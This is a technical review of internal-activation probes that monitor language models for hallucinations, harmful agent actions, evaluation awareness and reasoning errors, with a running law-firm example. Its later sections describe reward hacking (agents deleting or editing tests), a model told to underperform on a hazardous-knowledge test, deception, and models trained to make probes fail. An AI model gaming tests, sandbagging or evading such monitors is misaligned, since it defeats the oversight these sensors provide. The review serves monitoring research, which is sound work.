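$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar{z}_t, \qquad K = 8$$

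For harmless exchanges, the researchers add a penalty if the suspicious windows have very uneven scores. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes that also work during generation. Because the windows overlap, all eight can contain the same alarming word, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee evidence from different parts of the text. The gains were much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, at around 1% or less on the researchers' main measure.

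### Alarms in long agent sessions

An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a harmful step in the middle of legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a recurrent probe for this case. It reads one layer of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model, to detect when the model is helping with a cyberattack.

They divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label more than a million of them. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions made the probe much better at locating harm. On a version of the AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%, the probe scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests with chunk labels and 0.64 with session labels. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95.

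The researchers set the thresholds on whole sessions, so that the alarm went off in at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions. On new data, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with thresholds set the same way. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the probe's detection rate fell to 65.0%.

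The harmless test sessions were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser setting, and an attention probe flagged 1.62%. Language models that scored whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%, so a cascade could still remove many of the probe's false alarms.

In sessions that contained real harm, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many did seem harmful, so part of the difference comes from faulty labels.

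The alarm first went off during the earliest harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful sessions, and before that chunk in 279. It first went off later in 795 sessions, possibly too late to block the harmful action, and never went off in 168.

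## Testing whether a sensor reads what it claims to read

Suppose the law firm trains a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of each memo and scores the risk that the memo contains an invented citation. Its AUROC on new memos is 0.83, yet it may have learned nothing about citations. If half the memos cite one case, half cite twenty, and each citation has an independent 5% chance of being invented, then 5% of the short memos and 64% of the long ones contain an invention. Ranking these memos by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. Hidden states usually contain some information about a token's position, so a probe can easily pick up length. Such a probe would hold back sound memos for being long and let through a short memo whose only citation, *Harlow v. Brandt*, is invented.

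Real data have this problem too. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of a model's answers to 85% among the longest. For questions about chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for a classifier given only the answer's length. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the question raised the AUROC to just 0.858.

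Flawed labels can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Many researchers label an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, and a long answer can fail this test even when it is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, the AUROC of a detector based on Mistral-7B's token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one question set. Simple rules based on answer length did as well as some elaborate detectors.

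### Control tests

The law firm can run five tests on its probe. The length probe would pass some of them.

| Test | What a pass rules out | Does the length probe pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | A procedure that finds a pattern in any labels | Yes |
| Use a random direction instead of the probe's | A score that comes from picking the best of many layers, or from classes that almost any direction separates | Usually |
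| Train a classifier on the text alone | A probe that adds nothing to the words | No, if the classifier can use length |
| Compare cases of similar length, format and difficulty | A probe that depends on one of these | No |
| Keep all versions of a question on one side of the split | A probe that recognises questions it has seen | Yes |

A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new memos, because there is nothing to learn. A stricter test, based on a 2019 idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, assigns each question a random label and uses it for every version of that question. If a probe trained on these labels scores well on the test set, it can only be recognising questions. Neither test detects the problem with the length probe, because length does predict the true labels.

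A random direction used as a control has to go through the same selection as the probe. If the engineers tried the probe at 32 layers and kept the best, they should do the same for each random direction. Otherwise the probe could score higher just because its score is the best of 32 and the control's is not.

How much hidden states add to the text depends on what is being predicted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on hidden states with classifiers that see only the prompt. The probe gained at most about 3 percentage points in predicting whether an answer would be correct, which was within the noise, and 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. Correctness depends heavily on how obscure the question is, which the prompt shows, while refusing or making something up is a choice the model makes. The same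 probe was 98% accurate at spotting questions about events after the model's training data ended, but the text alone gave 94% to 95%, mostly because the questions mention the year.

A probe adds less when the baseline has more features. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUROC once the baseline included six features of the question. *Structured but Silent* (2026) sets a harder test, using 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong kind of task. Probes identified the right kind 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers.

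To control for length, engineers can calculate the AUROC separately within bands of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.980 in each quarter of the length range and 0.865 in the longest tenth, though that group had only 31 cases.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem helps show whether a probe detects errors or only difficulty, since a probe that responds only to difficulty would give every attempt the same score. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected five attempts at each of 50 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the average error score for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model the averages were 0.50 and 0.45, so that probe may have been responding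 mostly to difficulty. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts.

Format is harder to control, because a whole dataset may share one format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell three kinds of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B, using a different benchmark for each. The probe was right every time, but a probe that only told the benchmarks apart would have been too. When the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to chance.

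That fall was inevitable because each benchmark stood for one kind of reasoning, so removing the benchmark also removed the label. The experiment shows that these data can't separate reasoning from format, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Separating them would require examples of each kind of reasoning in each format.

**Splitting the data.** If a landlord question is in the training set and a rewording of it is in the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced a stronger form of this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* because they took many hidden states from each chain of reasoning. They split the data by question, so no probe was tested on a chain that had been used to train it.

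### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a difference-of-means probe for it in Llama-3.3-70B. On a benchmark of "testing" and "deployment" prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The researchers concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, which they took as a sign that such tests look artificial to models.

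Those baselines were too weak. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a simple word-count classifier on the same benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.515 with shuffled labels. The "testing" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts were real requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" could distinguish them. The comparison isn't quite fair because the classifier, unlike the probe, learned from the benchmark's own labels, but it does show that a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence of awareness.

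Noël also ran the random-direction test with the selection step included. An earlier study by Archit Manek had reported, for each model, the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Noël scrambled the labels used to define the direction and calculated the same statistic. The resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values. For the largest model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the published value was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

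A direct way to separate evaluation awareness from prompt format is to vary them independently. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and chatbot requests as real use. A language model then rewrote the chatbot requests as benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone instead had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the benchmark template. Devbunova then trained a second probe on tests and real requests in both formats, and the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

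The second probe also recognised every conversational test prompt. But these prompts all came from one dataset, and the probe's training and test examples came from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset.

Matching the examples helps, but the results can still depend on the wording chosen. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether they suggest a test. Noël kept the task text identical and tried 36 combinations of phrases that do or don't suggest a test on four Qwen models. Depending on the phrases, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and Noël's range includes both results. Four models are very few for a correlation, but similar experiments on two other model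 families also found both positive and negative correlations.

Averaging over more phrasings improved Noël's comparison between models, but adding more test prompts barely helped. A developer who wants to claim that a new model is more test-aware than the last should therefore build the probe with at least ten or so phrasings and report every score.

Researchers can also test a sensor on a model built so that they know what the sensor should detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well ten probes predict whether such a model will produce a predetermined marker. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and several others were close to chance.

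### Probes for reasoning failures

A probe trained on whether final answers are right may reveal little about the reasoning behind them. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each made 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems. For every wrong attempt, the researchers cut the reasoning off at several points and had the model continue 8 or 16 times from each. They then sorted the wrong attempts into three types:

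- **Capability gap:** the model almost never reaches the right answer, even from the start.
- **Near miss:** the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.
- **Single-step failure:** success is possible up to a certain step, after which no more than 10% of continuations succeed.

The probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe had to beat this classifier by 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, so it did not meet that threshold. After they removed the linear effects of length, difficulty and three other variables from the probe's scores, its AUROC dropped to 0.73 and 0.72.

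At a cut-off of 50%, the probe on the larger model missed 47% of near misses, 80% of capability gaps and 81% of single-step failures. It was still well calibrated overall, because only about 17% of all attempts were wrong, so high scores for many of the wrong ones had little effect on the average.

A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, read the same hidden states but tended to rank the failures in the opposite order. The first probe scored a single-step failure above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. Their training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

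No individual probe found the faulty step better than a simple rule that always picked the point a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning. On the smaller model, probes trained for this task came within two steps of the faulty one 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule. Averaging five probes gave a small lead over the rule under one of two training settings. The probes may have been at a disadvantage, because the software often read hidden states too early in the text and the labels came from only a few continuations.

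All these miss rates concern wrong answers. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how the probe scores right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Their method counts a continuation as a success even if it reaches the right answer through an invalid argument, so such answers are labelled "correct" and training pushes the probe towards scoring them highly. If the law firm trained a probe on whether memos reach the right conclusion, it should expect the probe to pass a memo whose correct conclusion rests on *Harlow v. Brandt*.

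The study also shows how a careless split can change a conclusion. When the researchers split the data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training set. The smaller model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.814 to 0.817. But the difference in miss rate between single-step failures and near misses, after controls, rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, which exceeded the 8-point minimum the researchers had set for counting a difference as an effect.

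### Information the model uses

A successful probe shows that people can decode some information from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information. For example, the assistant's hidden states might contain the length of the memo so far, even if the length doesn't affect how it chooses citations. An alarm based on information the model doesn't use can still be useful if the signal reliably accompanies the problem. But anyone who claims to have found why a model invents cases has to show that the model uses the information.

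The usual test is to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Engineers should do this offline, with saved prompts and a separate copy of the model, and never on live traffic. In the copy, they replace a hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the edit. They then let the copy continue and repeat the run with random directions of the same length. If the model uses the information, the probe's direction should change the behaviour more than the random ones do, and in the way the engineers predicted.

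Sahoo and colleagues compared their reasoning directions with 20 random ones. If $k$ of $N$ random directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

The p-value was 0.286, meaning that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With only 20 directions, the lowest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so a convincing test needs more.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a clear difference between the information that can be decoded from Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states and the information the model uses. G. and Lindsey studied the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, and its surprise at the latest token. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one it gave 1% has a surprise of 4.6. They grouped hidden states by surprise, by entropy and by two running averages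 of entropy, then averaged each group. In all four cases the averages formed an orderly curve, so the quantities were easy to decode.

Many of these representations had almost no causal effect. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along the entropy curve, the entropy of the model's output barely changed. But pushing them towards higher surprise raised the output's entropy, and pushing them towards lower surprise reduced it. An engineer could not have predicted from the probe results alone which representations would affect the output.

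Information can also affect one behaviour and not another. The same model can report whether someone else wrote the beginning of its answer. G. and Lindsey could reverse this report by replacing what the model had stored about the user's question. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the report, while the rest had the full effect.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Yuan and colleagues' probe detected reasoning errors from the first step with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. Steering against the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Averaging the 3-billion-parameter model's hidden states with those from a correct attempt reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero. The researchers concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But an edit that leaves a model unable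 to answer anything has probably broken its computation, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model used the signal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas had more success with a different edit. They copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer at once, and recorded which ones produced the right answer. They used these states to build a separate direction for each question. Turning one hidden state towards that direction raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 46% to 85%. Building the directions required the correct answers, so this isn't a way to improve a model in use. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the benefit. The researchers avoided using their probe's weights as the direction because those weights partly serve to cancel noise. A test that steers only along a probe's weights could therefore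 miss information that the model uses.

Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation-awareness probe gave a similarly weak result. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

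### When the data or the model changes

Every test so far relies on the sensor's data in use being similar to its test data. The two may differ when a client writes in another language or the assistant changes version.

**Language.** *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested hallucination probes on Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Singh took 2,242 Hindi questions with their source passages and used a dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the content words with English ones. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Probes trained on Hindi or English had AUROCs between 0.876 and 0.991 on the Hinglish answers. The English-trained probes scored 0.043 lower on average than probes trained on Hinglish, while the Hindi-trained ones scored slightly higher.

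These scores probably overstate how well the probes would work on real Hinglish. Each Hinglish test question is a rewrite of a Hindi question used to train the Hindi probes. Real speakers also mix the languages less predictably than a dictionary-based rewrite does. For one model, only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.06.

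The labels are another weak point. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference, so a correct answer in the wrong language would count as a hallucination. A probe could then score well partly by detecting the language of the answer.

**Domain and format.** Changing the task can lower a probe's performance much more. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from their own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Probes trained on arithmetic did worst, at 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types. A new prompt template can lower performance just as much, as Devbunova found by rewriting requests.

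Training a new version of a model can change which directions in the hidden states represent what. G. and Lindsey compared the original Llama-3.1-70B, reading web text, with the chat version, reading its own replies. The two models' directions for surprise were almost at right angles, and so were their directions for entropy. Within the chat model, the directions changed nearly as much when the researchers replaced its replies with another model's. Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes performed almost as well when trained on another model's text, so the effect of switching text seems to depend on what the probe is meant to detect.

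The law firm should therefore retrain its probe whenever the provider changes the model's weights. The old probe would run on the new version without an error message. If only the inputs change, the firm can first label a fresh sample. If the AUROC has not fallen but the false alarm rate has changed, a new threshold is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the probe needs training examples from the new inputs. The firm should make the same check if the number format changes.

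The fresh sample should include memos known to contain invented cases as well as sound ones. If the probe stops detecting invented cases, the only visible sign may be fewer alarms, which look the same as a drop in invented cases.

### Measuring a low false positive rate

Suppose the firm runs the probe on 10,000 harmless memos and gets 10 alarms. The estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the alarms are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For an expected number of alarms $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ is

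$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The chance of 10 or more alarms is only 2.5% at $\lambda = 4.8$, and the chance of 10 or fewer is only 2.5% at $\lambda = 18.4$. Dividing both values of $\lambda$ by 10,000 gives a false alarm rate between 0.048% and 0.184%. A service with a million harmless replies a day would therefore have between about 480 and 1,840 false alarms daily.

The precision of the measured false-alarm rate depends on the number of alarms. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ alarms, or 32% for 10 alarms and 10% for 100. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth, the firm would need roughly 100 alarms, which would take about 100,000 harmless memos. A rate of 0.01% would require a million memos. Small tests also make it hard to tell which of two probes is better. If two probes had the same true rate and the firm tested each on its own 10,000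 memos, a split at least as uneven as 10 and 20 alarms would occur about one time in ten.

As in the test for unchanged outputs, the examples need to be independent. The labels also need to be very accurate. If one in 1,000 of the memos labeled harmless contained an invented case, all 10 alarms could be correct. Someone should read every flagged memo before counting it as a false alarm.

### Cooperative models

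Models can be trained to make probes fail, and the studies in this section did not test probes on such models. Their results can support a claim that a probe detects citations invented by one version of an assistant in memos like those tested, but not a claim that the assistant would be unable to hide an invented citation.

The difference may be small for the law firm, because inventing cases by mistake doesn't involve hiding them. It matters much more for deception, which does involve hiding. The lie detectors described earlier did far worse on spontaneous deception than on instructed deception, even though nobody had trained the models to evade them. A developer who relies on a deception probe should therefore disclose whether its readings ever influenced the model's training.

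## What sensors have detected while text was being written

An alarm is most useful to the law firm if it goes off before *Harlow v. Brandt* reaches the client. Researchers have used sensors to monitor language models during long factual answers, tool calls, programming tasks and conversations. The sensors often identified the bad text well, but the signal usually appeared with the first bad words, not before them.

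### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 answers from five models, using the web-search labels described earlier. Each token of an invented name, date or citation counts as positive, and all other tokens count as negative. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reads layer 76 of 80.

A labelled entity is often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

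$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $p_i$ is the probe's score at token $i$, and $s$ runs over the labelled entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. Suppose "born in 2002" consists of four tokens that score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first part of the loss penalizes the three low scores and comes to 6.3 before weighting. The second part uses only the highest score and comes to 0.1. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

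The researchers compared the probes with scores that measure how uncertain the model's output was. Some use the probabilities of single tokens, while another, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled continuations differ in meaning. No score was best on every test. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
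| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe outperformed uncertainty scores most consistently on long answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the best uncertainty score did slightly better than the probe on trivia (0.938 against 0.918) and mathematics (0.852 against 0.845).

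Even the larger model's probe would often interrupt the law firm. At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine entities in long factual answers, it catches 65% of invented ones. If false alarms were independent, a memo with six genuine citations would have a 47% chance of triggering at least one. The test also covered only the entities that the labelling system had marked, so a live alarm might go off on other words.

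### Adapters that change the model

The last column of the table comes from probes trained together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers before the probe. The adapters make invented entities easier to detect, but they also change the hidden states from which the model computes its next token, so the model may write different text.

To limit the change, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

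$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adapters move the next-token probabilities. It is zero if nothing changes. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a shift to 55–45 gives a divergence of about 0.005 and a shift to 66–34 gives about 0.05.

The researchers measured the divergence on 750 prompts. They also had GPT-4.1 choose between the replies of the original and altered models, and tested both on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

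| Version | Divergence | Replies preferred to the original's | MMLU | AUROC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50% (no change) | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, default setting | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The headline adapter results use the default setting, which has a different, much weaker penalty and made the replies noticeably worse. The strong KL penalty preserved quality and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. The purely passive probe has an AUROC about 0.036 lower than the adapter with the strong KL penalty, but it leaves the output unchanged. With the adapter, even small shifts at each token can add up to different wording over a long reply.

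Obeso and colleagues also used the KL-penalized probes to stop answers midway. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the software replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

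### How soon the signal appears

The entity probes have not been shown to give warning before an error. In the tests, an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so it is final only when the model has finished writing the entity. A service could still act in time by delaying the text it shows. In one set of answers, half the labelled entities were at most five tokens long and 90% were at most 13, so software that held back the latest 13 tokens could finish scoring most citations before the user saw their first word.

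*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) directly measures the detection delay of a sensor that combines hidden states from several layers. The sensor's score crossed the alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. Stopping there would have avoided generating an average of 18.4 further tokens. About 72% of the tokens the sensor flagged were in invented entities, and it flagged 68% of the tokens in such entities.

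Finding the exact first token of an error is much harder. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) took text from three models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and labelled each token as sound, the start of a hallucination or its continuation. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of cases caught) and is 1 for a perfect detector. No detector scored above 0.35 on first tokens.

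Several of the detectors read the text in both directions, so they need the words that come after an error and can't run while text is being written. A simpler network that scores each token separately could run live, but its F1 score for detecting the first token of a hallucination was only between 0.22 and 0.35. On the model where it did best, its AUROC was 0.90, but about two in three of its alarms were false because only 2.4% of that model's tokens began a hallucination.

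The same study found that a second model reading the text, even a smaller one, could match or beat detection from the generating model's own hidden states. Obeso and colleagues similarly found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to another model's answers. For factual errors, then, much of the signal seems to come from how plausible the text is to a capable model reading it, rather than from information only the generating model has.

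A fast sensor doesn't necessarily give an early warning. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained five neural networks on Llama-2-7B's hidden states from all 32 layers and up to 96 generated tokens. Llama-2-7B answered questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Another language model, Mistral-7B, provided the training labels by judging whether the passage supported each answer. Simpler checks of wording and meaning provided a second set of labels for comparison.

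On 5,000 held-out questions, the best network had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.744 for one that averaged all the hidden states. The networks took only 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds per answer, while writing the answer took 4.33 seconds. Because the networks read the hidden states of the whole answer, these times don't measure how early they could give a warning, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether an early signal could trigger a correction. The software also padded short answers with zeros to 96 tokens, which may have revealed their length to the networks, so a comparison with length alone would have been useful.

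### Tool calls with invented details

An agent can also invent details in the instructions it sends to other software. For example, if a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the agent books one for 26 March, the date is valid but ungrounded. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* tests sensors for such errors on two models, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-xLAM-2.

To get labels, the researchers had a large Qwen model play a user who revealed the details of a request gradually. The model kept a hidden checklist of the details it had given so far. If the agent filled in a detail not yet ticked, the software labelled the call ungrounded. These labels agreed with a person's judgement 89% of the time, and a person corrected all the labels used for testing.

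The main detector uses an adapter without changing the agent's output. The original model writes the tool call while the adapter processes the same tokens, and the software ignores the adapter's output until the call is complete. The software then adds a special token, and the adapted model writes a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". This takes extra computation, so it is not a same-pass sensor, but it added less than 10 milliseconds per call on vLLM.

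The researchers compared it with a linear probe on the original hidden states and with a separate language model of about 4 billion parameters that they had trained on the same data to judge the text. They tested all three on new tasks similar to the training data, then on tasks from ToolAlpaca, a collection based on real software services.

| Detector | Qwen, similar tasks | Qwen, ToolAlpaca | Llama, similar tasks | Llama, ToolAlpaca |
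|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Separate judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Adapter | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

The AUROCs are not strictly comparable, because the probe's test excluded calls to the wrong tool and the other two detectors' test included them. In practice, the detectors differed most at a 1% false positive rate, where the adapter caught 38.7% of Qwen's ungrounded calls, the judge 28.3% and the passive probe only 3.8%.

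To find out when the signal appears, the researchers requested a verdict at several points in 500 tool calls. The adapted model gave "ungrounded" an average probability of 20% before the call began and 16% after the agent wrote the tool's name. The average rose to 95% once the agent wrote the name of the parameter whose value it was about to invent, such as "date".

The researchers conclude that the signal follows the error and does not predict it. That may be too strong, since they trained the adapter only on complete calls, and a sensor trained on unfinished calls might detect an earlier signal. They also measured the timing with the adapter, and the much weaker passive probe might behave differently.

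A signal that arrives with the invented parameter is still early enough to prevent harm. A tool call does nothing until other software carries it out, so a monitor can wait for the complete call and then block it. On this evidence, the monitor can't warn the agent beforehand that it is about to need a date it doesn't have.

In a test of such blocking on tasks similar to the training data, the agent completed 20.3% of tasks, up from 16.4%, when told only that its call had been blocked, and 22.1% when the message named the invented parameter. Naming the parameter also reduced the share of sound calls blocked from 9.4% to 2.9%. The agent corrected itself after 37% of specific messages, for example by asking the user for the date, and after 24% of general ones.

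### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, as when a programming agent deletes a test that its code fails. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, from March 2026, describes sensors for three models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained sparse autoencoders on hidden states from the last four layers, then trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions apart. To test the sensor, they fine-tuned further versions on data containing 5% to 90% reward hacking. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was an attempt to game the scoring.

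F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for direct answers from the versions trained with some reward hacking. When the models reasoned in writing first, Llama's scores were highest near the beginning and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on how much reward hacking was in its training data.

The training labels don't justify reading Llama's early signal as advance warning of cheating. They record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text involved cheating. Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states from the first token, so the classifier could be recognizing the version. Agreement with GPT-4o is some evidence against this, but if 90% of a version's answers were cheating, a classifier that flagged every answer would still have an F1 of 0.95.

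*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by labelling what a single model did in each attempt. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem, with at most 600 tokens per turn. In some problems it could edit the tests as well as its solution. GPT-5.4 examined the final files for deleted tests, answers copied into the code and similar shortcuts. The dataset has 173,561 attempts, and the 315 problems used for testing did not appear in training.

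The main sensor scores each token of the last turn from the hidden states at layers 18 and 24, then averages the eight highest scores. The test compared cheating and honest attempts at the same problem, so the sensor couldn't do well by recognizing which problems invite cheating. The sensor's average AUROC was 0.987. Probing the hidden states after asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and inserting a fixed answer of "Yes" gave 0.990 to 0.993 but needed another pass. A copy of the model prompted to judge the text scored 0.785.

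The hidden states added little to a careful inspection of the finished files. A simple classifier using 22 features of the code and tests scored 0.985. It did better than the hidden-state sensor when the agent could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981) and worse when the agent could not (0.973 against 0.997). Combining the file features with several hidden-state scores gave a combined score of 0.997.

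The sensor can give a reading before the files exist. Three-quarters of the way through the last turn, its AUROC was 0.949, with at most 150 tokens left before the software ran the tests, or just under four seconds at the speed the researchers measured. A quarter of the way through, it was only 0.716 on problems with protected tests. The researchers did not mark where each shortcut began, so the sensor may have been reacting to cheating code that the agent had already written.

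The sensor was much worse at detecting attempts to cheat when the researchers labeled only successful cheating as positive. An attempt can fail, for instance, when an agent deletes one test but its code still fails another. On problems with editable tests, the sensor's AUROC for detecting attempts fell from 0.981 to 0.650. Another hidden-state detector fell from 0.962 to 0.303, worse than guessing, because it had been trained to treat failed attempts as harmless.

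Nearly all the cheating was in response to instructions, such as a prompt that told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". With a neutral prompt, it cheated in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. Reassuringly, the detectors still had AUROCs of 0.96 or more on separate attempts without the permissive wording. But the study can't show how often or how visibly a deployed agent would cheat.

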